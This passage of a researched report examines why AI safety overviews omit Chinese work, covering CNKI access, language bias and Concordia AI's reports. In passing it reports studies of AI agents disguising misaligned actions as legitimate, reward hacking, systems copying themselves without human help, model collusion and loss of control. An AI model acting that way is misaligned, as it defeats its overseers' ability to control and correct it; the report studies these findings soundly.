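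Access to the suspended material returned at different times. Hong Kong's Lingnan University Library (2023) announced in July that it could use the theses again. In North America, the University of Toronto's Cheng Yu Tung East Asian Library (2024) had regained access to conference proceedings by March 2024, but to only three subject series of theses, and those only for testing. By April, CDL reported that CNKI had restored theses in every series.

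The suspension no longer explains why an overview lacks Chinese theses or conference papers. Academia Sinica announced in *即日起續訂CNKI中國知網資料庫並擴大使用內容* (2025) that one of its institutes in Taiwan had renewed its CNKI subscription and extended it to conference papers. East View's *China Master's Theses* (2025) shows that the distributor was selling master's theses abroad in all ten subject series in November 2025.

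A compiler's access now depends mostly on what their library buys. CDL lists four series of theses for the University of California: literature, history and philosophy; politics, military affairs and law; education and social sciences; and economics and management. East View puts electronics and information science, where most AI theses would be, in a series that is not on CDL's list. A University of California researcher might therefore be able to open a thesis on the politics of AI but not one on making a model safe. Hong Kong Polytechnic University has the information technology series, according to PolyU Library's *China Doctoral Dissertations Full-text Database & China Masters' Theses Full-Text Database* page.

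Journal subscriptions also vary between institutions. The University of Manchester says it is one of only two British libraries with CNKI's journals in all ten subject areas. People without a subscribing institution can pay for individual downloads. Liu and colleagues' paper, however, is free on the journal's website.

### Screening and reading

A compiler who has found a Chinese paper may still exclude it because of its language. AI safety overviews give little information about how often this happens, but medical reviewers have studied it. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* assessed 300 randomly chosen reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict methods. Of these reviews, 27% openly excluded non-English studies, and another 35% stated no language rule. Reviewers explicitly searched for non-English studies in 39% of cases,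 but only 15% of all the reviews included any.

The gap between searching and including was even wider in child health. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* covers 129 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The reviewers looked for non-English studies in 128 of them, but only 15 included any. Non-English studies made up 34 of the 780 studies analyzed, or 4.4%. The reviewers may have searched in the wrong places or rejected what they found, or there may have been little to find. Whatever the reason, a review's statement that its search had no language restriction is weak evidence that it covers work in other languages.

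Reading non-English work also takes extra time and money. *Expediting systematic reviews* summarises research which found that reviewers who include non-English studies put more effort into finding them and have to pay for translation. Machine translation has made this cheaper, but someone still has to check technical terms before relying on a result. A small team sorting thousands of links in a few weeks therefore has a reason to leave the Chinese ones until last.

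### Reports, WeChat articles and forums

Chinese writing on AI safety outside the academic databases includes institute reports, standards, and researchers' talks, which are posted as transcripts on WeChat. Scopus and Web of Science don't index WeChat posts, and general search engines outside China find few of them.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows how much material on AI risk is available to someone who reads Chinese. The newsletter traces the views of three senior scientists: Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Most of its sources are in Chinese on local platforms, and many are speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted in English. In 2015, Huang was writing about machines that could surpass the human brain. Zhang warned in 2022 that people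 had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

These are mostly opinion rather than research, so a technical review could reasonably omit them. They matter more to an overview of what scientists in different countries believe about AI risk. A compiler who relied on English sources could easily conclude that nobody in China discusses the subject, an assumption Logogram calls "quite silly".

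Hand-compiled reviews have a similar gap when they draw on English-language forums. The Shallow Review took posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a researcher who explains an idea on WeChat has no equivalent route into it. Logogram has the impression that the three scientists' views haven't been debated the way ideas are on LessWrong, and one reader responded by asking whether someone should build an Alignment Forum on WeChat. Chinese researchers appear to play a small part in these forums, though nobody seems to have counted their posts. But Logogram notes that many younger Chinese researchers follow the discussion on X and other international platforms.

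### What leaving out non-English work does to a review

Whether these omissions change a review's conclusions is a separate question. Researchers in medicine and conservation have tested it, with mixed results.

The clearest evidence of bias concerning China comes from drug trials. *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2020) covers 891 trials from English and Chinese registries. Researchers register trials before anyone knows the results, so the sample didn't depend on whether or where they later published. By August 2019, 470 of the trials had appeared in journals. Those with positive findings were more likely than those with negative findings to be in English-language journals and databases. A reviewer who searched only in English would therefore tend to overestimate how well the drugs worked.

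In acupuncture, however, adding Chinese-language trials to a review without allowing for their quality could make its estimate less accurate. *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias* compares 319 Chinese-language trials with 352 in other languages, taken from 45 reviews. The Chinese-language trials tended to report larger effects, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.91), where 1 would mean no difference. They were also more likely to have weak or unclear safeguards against bias. In 97% of them, patients or staff may have known who was receiving the real treatment, compared with 51% of the others.

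Similar concerns apply to other Chinese trials. *Bibliometric and content analysis of the Cochrane Complementary Medicine Field specialized register* cites a telephone survey of researchers in China who had published trials described as randomized. The survey could confirm random assignment for only 7% of the trials. The paper also cites a 1998 review in which 99% of Chinese trials of treatments other than acupuncture reported positive results, which suggests that many negative results went unpublished.

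Several comparisons in medicine found that language restrictions made little difference. *Expediting systematic reviews* reports that Moher and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated treatment effects between reviews with and without a language restriction. Jüni and colleagues found that excluding non-English studies made the estimates more conservative. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* explains that Morrison and colleagues later examined five studies of the question, and *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials* reports that they found no evidence of systematic bias.

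These results are reassuring for an average medical review. But if non-English studies are as rare in most reviews as they were in child health, removing them can't change the average much. The comparison also includes only studies that reviewers found, so it can't show what the ones they missed would have added.

In conservation, leaving out non-English work mainly reduced coverage. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* reports a search of 419,679 papers in 16 languages for tests of conservation measures. The researchers found 1,234 eligible studies in languages other than English and 4,412 in English, so an English-only review would have missed about 22% of the total. The non-English studies expanded the geographic area covered by evidence by 12–25% and the number of species by 5–32%, although their designs tended to be weaker. Konno, Akasaka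 and colleagues (2020) warn in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses* that such omissions can also distort combined estimates in ecology.

#### What carries over to AI safety

The conservation result is the more useful comparison because most AI safety overviews describe a field and don't combine results into a single estimate. Leaving out Chinese-language work is likely to create gaps in the topics an overview covers, though these may differ in size from the gaps in conservation. Conservation studies depend heavily on where a species lives, whereas a technique for making a language model refuse dangerous requests should work in much the same way in China and the United States. The loss is probably smaller for technical methods and larger for regulation, standards and tests of how models behave in Chinese.

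The figures on treatment effects don't apply to AI safety research. The findings about poor randomisation and blinding concern how doctors run trials, so they aren't evidence about the quality of Chinese-language AI papers. The pattern that Jia and colleagues found could also occur in AI safety if researchers send their most impressive results to English-language conferences and leave the rest in theses. No one can check this, because there is no registry of planned AI safety experiments.

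An overview that omits a Chinese text may also still include its results from an English paper. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* points out that authors sometimes publish the same work in their own language, perhaps as a thesis, and again as an English article. This is probably common in AI, where a doctoral student may write several English conference papers and then a thesis in Chinese. Counting that thesis as a separate omission would overstate how much research the overview missed.

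### When the paper is already in English

Much of China's work on frontier AI safety, including papers like SALAD-Bench, is in English and free to read, so language can't explain why overviews leave it out. One reason may be that there is less of it to include. ETO finds that authors at Chinese institutions are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research overall, at least among papers with English titles or abstracts. Three other causes are also plausible.

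Compilers tend to include work by people they know or follow. The Shallow Review builds in this advantage by automatically adding papers by its listed researchers to the pool, which it does not do for papers by an unfamiliar team in Shanghai. The arXiv search treats both groups equally, but it uses only three terms, so it would miss an English paper about "the safety of large language models" unless the paper also contained a phrase such as "AI safety". This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial because nobody has compared how often papers from the two groups reach the pool.

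**Differing definitions.** An overview may exclude the subjects in which Chinese researchers are most active. One of Logogram's readers looked through CSET's Map of Science, which groups related papers into clusters, and found only eight AI safety clusters in which more than 10% of papers came from China. Most of those the reader named were about adversarial robustness and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), explainability or safe reinforcement learning. The check was informal, but overviews do differ on whether to include such subjects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad definition would include much of this work, while the Shallow Review leaves out security, which could remove many papers on attacks and backdoors from any country. The evidence for this cause is better than for personal networks because the exclusions are written down, but it is unclear how many Chinese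 papers they remove.

**Quality and relevance.** Compilers may read Chinese papers and decide that they add little. Logogram, which is sympathetic to Chinese safety research, supports this view in several cases. It describes Liu and colleagues' paper as meandering and sometimes confused. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AI system human values, then says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult. Logogram also doubts that SafeWork-R1, a Shanghai AI Lab model that Zhou presents as safe by design, differs much from models trained in the usual way. It considers other SafeWork research less relevant to the major risks of frontier AI.

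The same newsletter credits Shanghai AI Lab with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so poor quality can't justify leaving out Chinese research as a whole. How relevant a paper seems also depends on what the compiler already knows. Someone who has followed a debate on LessWrong for years will quickly see why a paper from that circle matters, and may take a paper with different terms and references less seriously. To separate quality from familiarity, reviewers could rate a mixed set of papers with names and institutions hidden, though unusual phrasing or citations might still reveal where some papers came from.

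## Dedicated reports on AI safety research in China

Someone compiling a field overview who doesn't read Chinese can start with publications that describe China's AI safety work in English. The best known come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that publishes a report called *State of AI Safety in China*, a database of technical papers and a newsletter. Researchers outside China have written narrower studies of the Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes.

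### The editions of State of AI Safety in China

The first edition came out in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post that reproduces the executive summary. Concordia AI wanted to help people abroad understand what people in China think and do about AI safety. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the report with other attendees at the summit.

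The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) is a set of 107 slides published in May. One chapter covers technical research, and the rest cover diplomacy, Chinese law and policy, company practice, expert views and public opinion. Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded that Chinese research on frontier AI safety had become more relevant and more plentiful since the first edition, but that companies appeared to have done little about frontier risks in the models they released.

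*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists a subsequent 2025 edition among its references. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition, with an interactive companion website, on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The 2026 edition is the place to start for current figures. The counts below come from the May 2024 slides and an update in early 2025. They end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, so they describe an earlier stage of the field.

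The strength of the evidence varies widely between chapters. For public opinion, Zhou, Ng and Tse found only one new poll in the six months before May 2024. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that further development of AI might lead to loss of control, but the three authors warn that more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and that it isn't clear what "loss of control" meant. The chapter on technical research has stronger evidence because it uses written rules for what to count.

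### How Concordia AI selects papers

For the May 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024. To be included, a paper had to relate to frontier AI safety, study a frontier model and have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".

The database starts in April 2023, so it excludes earlier work such as Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper on controlling artificial general intelligence. Because preprints qualify, a paper can enter the database as soon as its authors post it online. This suits a fast-moving field, but it means the database mixes peer-reviewed and unreviewed work.

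Zhou, Ng and Tse cover safety rather than security. They leave out lethal autonomous weapons and the security of model weights, data and computing facilities. They include the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of models to adversarial attack, though both topics could also count as security. Where the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" is ambiguous, they translate it as "AI safety/security". This is sensible because it shows English readers where the translator couldn't be sure.

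The database covers work on frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. The slides include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in this category but not GPT-3. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, and say they chose it to get a clearly defined dataset.

The rule affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, more than some other topics. According to the slides, interpretability makes up a small share of the database partly because much of the work uses smaller models. The low share is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers neglect the topic. A compiler whose overview includes interpretability work on small models would need to search for the Chinese papers separately.

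**Chinese authors.** The methods slide doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be to count as "substantial". One featured paper came from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so most of a paper's authors probably don't have to be in China.

It is also unclear whether "Chinese" refers to where authors work or who employs them. The database includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in China. It also includes ByteDance's Responsible AI team, although Zhou, Ng and Tse left ByteDance off their map of research groups because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. The definition used here depends on the institution's location, so papers from Microsoft Research Asia are Chinese-affiliated, but a paper written entirely by ByteDance staff in the United States is not. An auditor who uses the database to measure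 recall should check for such cases before counting every entry as Chinese-affiliated.

Concordia AI sorted the selected papers by research direction, using categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. The categories are alignment, robustness, monitoring (which includes evaluations and interpretability) and "systemic safety", which covers wider risks such as scientific misuse and deepfakes. These categories make the papers easier to compare with Western work, but they may be a poor fit for research based on a different division of the subject.

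### Whether the database includes papers in Chinese

The May 2024 slides don't state which languages Concordia AI searched. They refer readers to the "Guide" tab of the database for the full method, so an auditor should check there first.

The database seems to consist mainly of English papers. It accepts preprints, which researchers in this field usually write in English, and well-known entries such as SALAD-Bench and Flames are in English. Zhou, Ng and Tse judged the research groups by awards from nine machine-learning conferences and a citation-based ranking, both of which favour people who publish in English. The database may still include some Chinese-language papers. Judging by the monthly averages, it had fewer than 300 entries at the end of 2024, so someone who reads Chinese could check every one in a day.

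Other chapters of the report use Chinese-language material extensively. One covers two newspaper articles from late 2023 in which Gao Wen, a co-author of the Liu paper, warned that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. One newspaper belongs to the Central Party School and the other to the Communist Party's Publicity Department. The same chapter describes an article on AI and biosecurity by a researcher at a think tank under China's cabinet. Concordia AI's staff clearly read this literature, but they treat it as evidence of expert opinion and don't add it to the count of technical papers.

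The report can therefore help a compiler with both kinds of omission. Its database can be used to find English papers by researchers in China, and its chapters on policy and expert views lead to texts in Chinese. The number of papers per month is very weak evidence of how much technical research exists in Chinese journals and theses.

### Whether the counts can be compared

In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the newsletter's review of 2024, gives figures of about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024.

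The increases from six to 15 and from seven to 18 are mostly the same rise rather than two successive ones, because both sets of figures begin in April 2023 and overlap for about 13 months.

Because the two sets of figures overlap, they can also be checked against each other. If the 13 months in the May 2024 edition ran from April 2023 to April 2024, the first seven months had about 42 papers (7 × 6) and the next six had about 90 (6 × 15). The later update implies about 63 papers for April to December 2023 (9 × 7) and 207 for 2024 up to mid-December (11.5 × 18). Subtracting one set from the other gives an estimate for each shorter period.

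| Period | Calculation | Estimated papers | Papers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 6 |
| November and December 2023 | 63 − 42 | 21 | about 10 |
| January to April 2024 | 90 − 21 | 69 | about 17 |
| May to mid-December 2024 | 207 − 69 | 138 | about 18 |

These are estimates from rounded averages, and Concordia AI did not publish them in this form, but the two sets are consistent. The May 2024 edition referred to "Chinese authors" and the update to papers "by Chinese institutions", but the change of wording doesn't seem to have altered the totals much. A small change could go unnoticed, since rounding alone could move the estimate for November and December 2023 by about four papers a month in either direction.

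Most of the increase in the table came in the winter of 2023–24. The publication rate then barely changed for the rest of 2024, which is consistent with Concordia AI's suggestion that interest might have levelled off after ChatGPT's release drove it up. The May 2024 edition came out just after the sharpest part of the rise, so quoting only that edition would make growth look much faster than it does in the full series.

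The counts of research groups are harder to compare. Concordia AI listed 13 key groups in October 2023, 11 in May 2024 and 24 in December 2024. The drop in May 2024 came from a stricter rule. Each group now needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers in the past year. People in those positions have usually guided the research. Zhou, Ng and Tse removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. They believed that the number of Chinese groups interested in AI safety was still growing.

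The rise from 11 to 24 may also be partly due to the method. Concordia AI again required three papers, but by December its database covered more than 20 months instead of 13. If it counted papers over the whole period, a researcher who published one every seven months would have missed the threshold in May and met it in December without publishing any faster. Concordia AI suggests instead that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, because the number of groups doubled while the number of papers held steady, but a longer window would produce the same pattern. An auditor could distinguish between the two explanations by applying a 12-month window to both dates.

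Zhou, Ng and Tse also tried to assess the quality of the groups. In eight of the 11, at least one of the researchers guiding the safety work had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. The three authors infer that the groups are likely to produce good safety research, but call the measures incomplete and slow to reflect recent work. The honours mostly recognise earlier papers on other subjects, so they are evidence of the researchers' general ability, not of the quality of the safety papers.

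### The newsletter

Each issue of *AI Safety in China* reports developments in Chinese policy, diplomacy, technical research and expert opinion since the previous one. In May 2024, Concordia AI described it as a fortnightly publication with more than 700 subscribers in AI companies, governments, think tanks and the media. The schedule has varied since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months because the staff had been busy with the French AI summit and other research, while four numbered briefs appeared between 10 September and 29 October 2026. The number of papers in an issue therefore depends on the editors' schedule and on how much researchers publish.

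The newsletter is especially useful for finding Chinese-language reports that state bodies publish outside academic journals. For instance, *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The issue also covers the think tank's tests of coding models, most of which lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Searches of arXiv, Scopus or Web of Science would probably not find either publication.

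The newsletter covers technical papers as well as policy news. One issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), summarizes several Chinese papers on how AI agents fail. The papers document agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and agents that disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones. The same issue covers a final regulation on AI companions and a draft AI law by legal scholars in Nanjing. A compiler can use these summaries to find primary sources, but the editors choose what to include, so the newsletter is a poor basis for counting papers.

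The review of 2024 reports that Concordia AI's databases held more than 40 Chinese evaluations of AI safety, and that at least three government-backed research institutions had published benchmarks or evaluations for frontier risks. It also reports that forums on AI safety and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai rose from 10 of 133 in 2023 (about 8%) to 15 of 107 in 2024 (about 14%). Concordia AI organised a safety forum at the 2024 event, so its own work probably accounts for a little of the increase.

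### Studies of China's AI safety institutes

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* examines who does the work of an AI safety institute in China, because the country had no obvious equivalent. At the end of 2024, Concordia AI noted that China still had no national institute, although the Shanghai and Beijing city governments had set up AI safety labs that year. Nothing more had emerged about what the Shanghai lab was doing.

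The survey found the work spread across several organisations, including Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT. Concordia AI's review of 2024 similarly describes several Chinese institutions as doing parallel work in research, standards or international cooperation. The survey is useful to someone compiling a field overview who wants to find state-linked research, but not for finding work by most universities and companies.

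In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the French AI summit and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Because there had been little public reporting on the Association, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, studied what it does and how it is set up, and published the results that June. The study's title credits "some of China's top AI thinkers" with building it. Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a short notice about the study from the employer of one of its authors, describes the Association's arrival as a "pivotal moment" for the governance of frontier AI in China, but one with substantial domestic challenges.

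The Association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "Network" describes it more accurately than "Association". According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, it began without its own budget and staff and brought together people who already worked at Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and elsewhere. Their papers probably list those employers, so a search for the Association as an author affiliation may find almost nothing even if its members do research.

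AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that a company safety pledge, organised by CAICT in December 2024, was brought under the Association at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The new version put slightly more weight on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. The article is useful alongside the original study because it covers what the Association did after its launch.

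### Concordia AI's access and interests

Concordia AI advises on policy in China, organises conferences and has a seat on an expert committee of the country's AI Industry Alliance. Its staff can hear about a standard or a new research group early and read the documents in the original Chinese, access that a team in London or Washington would struggle to match.

The same connections give Concordia AI interests in the subject it reports on. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025, with Shanghai AI Lab. It then worked with a company, the model developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of that paper's eight contributors work for Concordia AI and the other three for Z.AI. Concordia AI also runs a platform that rates the risks of models from 15 developers around the world (*10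 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). It has reason to keep its distance from the developers it rates and reports on, and joint projects make this harder.

Money is another possible source of pressure. In the May 2024 slides, Concordia AI disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that no government or political group funds it, that the fees had nothing to do with the report and that it believes its findings are objective. It didn't name the companies, so readers can't check whether any of them appear in the chapter on company practice.

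ChinaTalk argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, partly because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Public-security authorities oversee this system. An organisation in Beijing has few ways to pay for a long report without clients or partners in the industry, which makes consulting fees less surprising.

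The May 2024 edition provides some evidence of independence. In it, Zhou, Ng and Tse criticised both organisations that later became partners. They noted that Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have reduced reward hacking (a model's exploiting flaws in its training signal) without showing how it had measured success, and that Zhipu AI's definition of safety focused on harmful, toxic or controversial content, with no sign of work on frontier risks. They also questioned Ant Group's claim that nearly 20% of its large-model staff worked on ethics, which outsiders could not verify. Since these criticisms came before the partnerships, it is worth comparing the 2026 edition's treatment of Shanghai AI Lab and Z.AI with what Concordia AI wrote in 2024.

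The paper counts are less open to influence from these interests than the judgements about companies are. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. If its share was similar in 2024, removing all its papers would lower the monthly average from 18 to about 16 and would not change the overall trend. Anyone can also recount the entries in the database, but an assessment of whether a company takes safety seriously is much harder to check.

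Concordia AI's staff also help write international overviews, including the Singapore Consensus. Ng, who presented the State of AI Safety findings in *AI Policy in China* (2024), co-wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Agreement between one of these overviews and *State of AI Safety in China* may come from the same people, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### The dispute over convergence

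The most serious criticism concerns interpretation. In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Their evidence was that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued a joint statement with France and agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States. Tse and Ng gave foreign listeners a similar message that month in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The Council, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, introduced the episode by saying that AI safety was much more advanced in China than people generally appreciated, and that international coordination was therefore "quite possible".

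Promoting international cooperation is one of Concordia AI's three main areas of work, so a finding of convergence supports its mission. The diplomatic events show that governments were willing to talk and to sign general statements, but not that officials in Beijing and London mean the same thing by "safety".

Alex Colville of China Media Project makes this objection about a belief he saw spreading among Western AI policy researchers in the year to July 2025. He argues that Chinese standards put political content first and that many companies behind the December 2024 safety pledge helped write those standards. Concordia AI had described the pledge as matching international priorities on frontier safety research, while noting that the implementation details were unclear. The pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance, which Concordia AI advises.

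Concordia AI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to Colville, but its reports already contain many of the facts he relies on. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that Chinese industry associations focused mainly on content and data security. According to the 2024 review, the TC260 document behind the mandatory checks on chatbots covers violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial offences. Colville and Concordia AI therefore agree on much of what the documents contain, but differ over how much the newer passages on frontier risks matter compared with the older content rules.

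Later evidence on company behaviour supports a cautious view. AI Frontiers reported that, by October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed a set of international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Concordia AI had called implementation the critical question in early 2025.

Someone compiling an overview can rely less on Concordia AI by checking its account of policy against China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly newsletter that monitors government filings and standards in the original Chinese. Comparing the two for the same month would show which documents each left out. For technical papers, the closest equivalent is to search arXiv and CNKI directly, because a second newsletter wouldn't reveal how many papers both had missed.

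## Which Chinese work reaches the overviews

The six documents in this section differ in subject and place of publication, and four are in English. Ji, Qiu and colleagues, a team led from Peking University, posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* on arXiv in 2023. Lang, Huang and Li of Alibaba presented *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* at AAAI, a peer-reviewed AI conference, in 2025. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can copy themselves. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab measured dangerous abilities across many models, using the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. It updated the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

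The other two are in Chinese. One is a November 2025 safety report from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which English readers can access through ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The other is Liu and colleagues' 2021 journal paper on controlling artificial general intelligence.

The table compares them with the Shallow Review, the International AI Safety Report and, as the academic survey, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's systematic review. "Unconfirmed" means the overview may or may not cite the document. Every entry in the International AI Safety Report column is unconfirmed, so the findings below are based on the other two overviews.

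| Document | Language and venue | Main result | Shallow Review | Bengio and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | English; arXiv, later a journal | A framework for alignment research | Listed among related reviews, apparently under its journal title | Unconfirmed | Too late |
| Lang, Huang and Li | English; AAAI conference | Debate helps a weak model supervise a strong one | Listed under two topics | Unconfirmed | Too late |
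| Pan and colleagues | English; arXiv | 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves | Lead authors named | Unconfirmed | Too late |
| Shanghai AI Lab | English; arXiv | No model crossed a red line | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Too late |
| CAICT | Chinese; think-tank report | 11 of 15 models rated medium or high risk | Not in the China entry; largely out of scope | Unconfirmed | Too late |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese; journal | Causes of and countermeasures to loss of control | Too early | Unconfirmed | Eligible, but the search misses it |

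Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh last ran their search on 1 November 2023, too early to include five of the six documents. One of the five, the Peking University survey, had been on arXiv for only a couple of days, and the databases they searched hold few preprints. They could have included the sixth, Liu and colleagues' paper, but the search terms miss it.

### The four documents in English

The Peking University survey by Ji and colleagues divides the field into forward alignment, which means training a system to behave well, and backward alignment, which means checking and governing it afterwards. The survey reports no new experiments, so an overview that omits it leaves out a way of organising the subject. Researchers elsewhere use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether different safety techniques would fail for the same reasons, takes the term "forward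 alignment" from the survey.

The Shallow Review lists "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey" among related reviews. This appears to be the title of the survey's journal version, so an auditor who searched only for the original title would wrongly record the survey as omitted.

Lang, Huang and Li used debate to help supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their human supervisors. They used a small model to stand in for the human and a large one for the advanced AI. Copies of the large model first argue for opposing answers to a question. The small model then learns to answer such questions using these arguments, and its answers to new questions become the training data for the large model. The large model did better with this method than when the small model supervised it without the debate.

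This paper joins two lines of research that people often pursue separately, so an overview that omits it leaves out a method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists the paper under both. But the paper is in this sample because that review lists it, so the listing isn't evidence of good coverage.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded that their own models posed minimal risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested a wider range of systems and reported that 11 of 32 could make a working copy of themselves without human help.

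Critics have mostly questioned what such a result means. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum post about the team's earlier paper, accepts that the models plausibly crossed a red line but points out that they were fairly weak. It argues that researchers need to distinguish several such lines and find out how much the surrounding software contributes. In the Fudan tests, the model's files were already on the machine. Working for the British AI Security Institute, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues also tested harder steps in *RepliBench*, such as obtaining computing power. They found that none of the five models they tested posed a credible threat.

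An overview that omits the Fudan paper loses a finding that conflicts with better-known ones. Arb Research names the paper's first three authors, alongside the RepliBench team, in the self-replication entry of its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The entry gives a count of three papers, and at least one is very probably by the Fudan authors.

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report evaluated models for seven dangers. The lab set two thresholds for each danger: a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. The lab couldn't rule out that models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

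An overview that omits this report leaves out results that put many models and several dangers on one scale. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the update, covers five of the seven dangers, so an overview that cites only the update would miss biological and chemical risks and collusion between models. If the Shallow Review includes the 2025 report, it is probably among the 34 papers on capability evaluations or the 57 on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make models misbehave).

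### A closer look at the CAICT report

CAICT tested how safely 15 models write code in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the overall ratings:

| Rating | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 | 7% |
| Low risk | 3 | 20% |
| Medium risk | 9 | 60% |
| High risk | 2 | 13% |

A think tank inside the industry ministry put 11 of 15 domestic models in its two worst categories. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so they can't be used to rank companies. They also aren't a good estimate for Chinese models in general, since 60% of the sample came from one developer, and they don't show whether foreign models would have done better on the same tests.

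Other results in the report are harder to interpret. CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering and found that 6% of it involved "sensitive categories". CAICT calls this a new type of "content security risk", which suggests that the test was at least partly about forbidden content. The report also describes a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit such output. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

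Researchers at Peking University found that R1 kept reasoning without stopping when given the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree". Strings of random characters could have the same effect. This is a security flaw because someone could use it to waste a provider's computing power.

The Shallow Review leaves out the CAICT report, whose measurements bear on Arb Research's statement in the review that Chinese companies "often don't attempt to be safe". The China entry cites little testing to support this, and its only safety result for a particular model is that MiniMax's M2 did fine on "one very basic red-team test". The CAICT ratings would have partly supported the judgement, since most of the 15 models did badly, but they would also have given some reason to qualify it, since four had low or controllable risk.

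### ChinAI's translations

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, which publishes a translation or summary most weeks. Subscribers vote on which document he should cover, so what reaches English depends partly on their interests. They chose the announcement of CAICT's 2026 tests. Because it contained few details, Ding translated part of the November 2025 report, which explains the previous round of tests.

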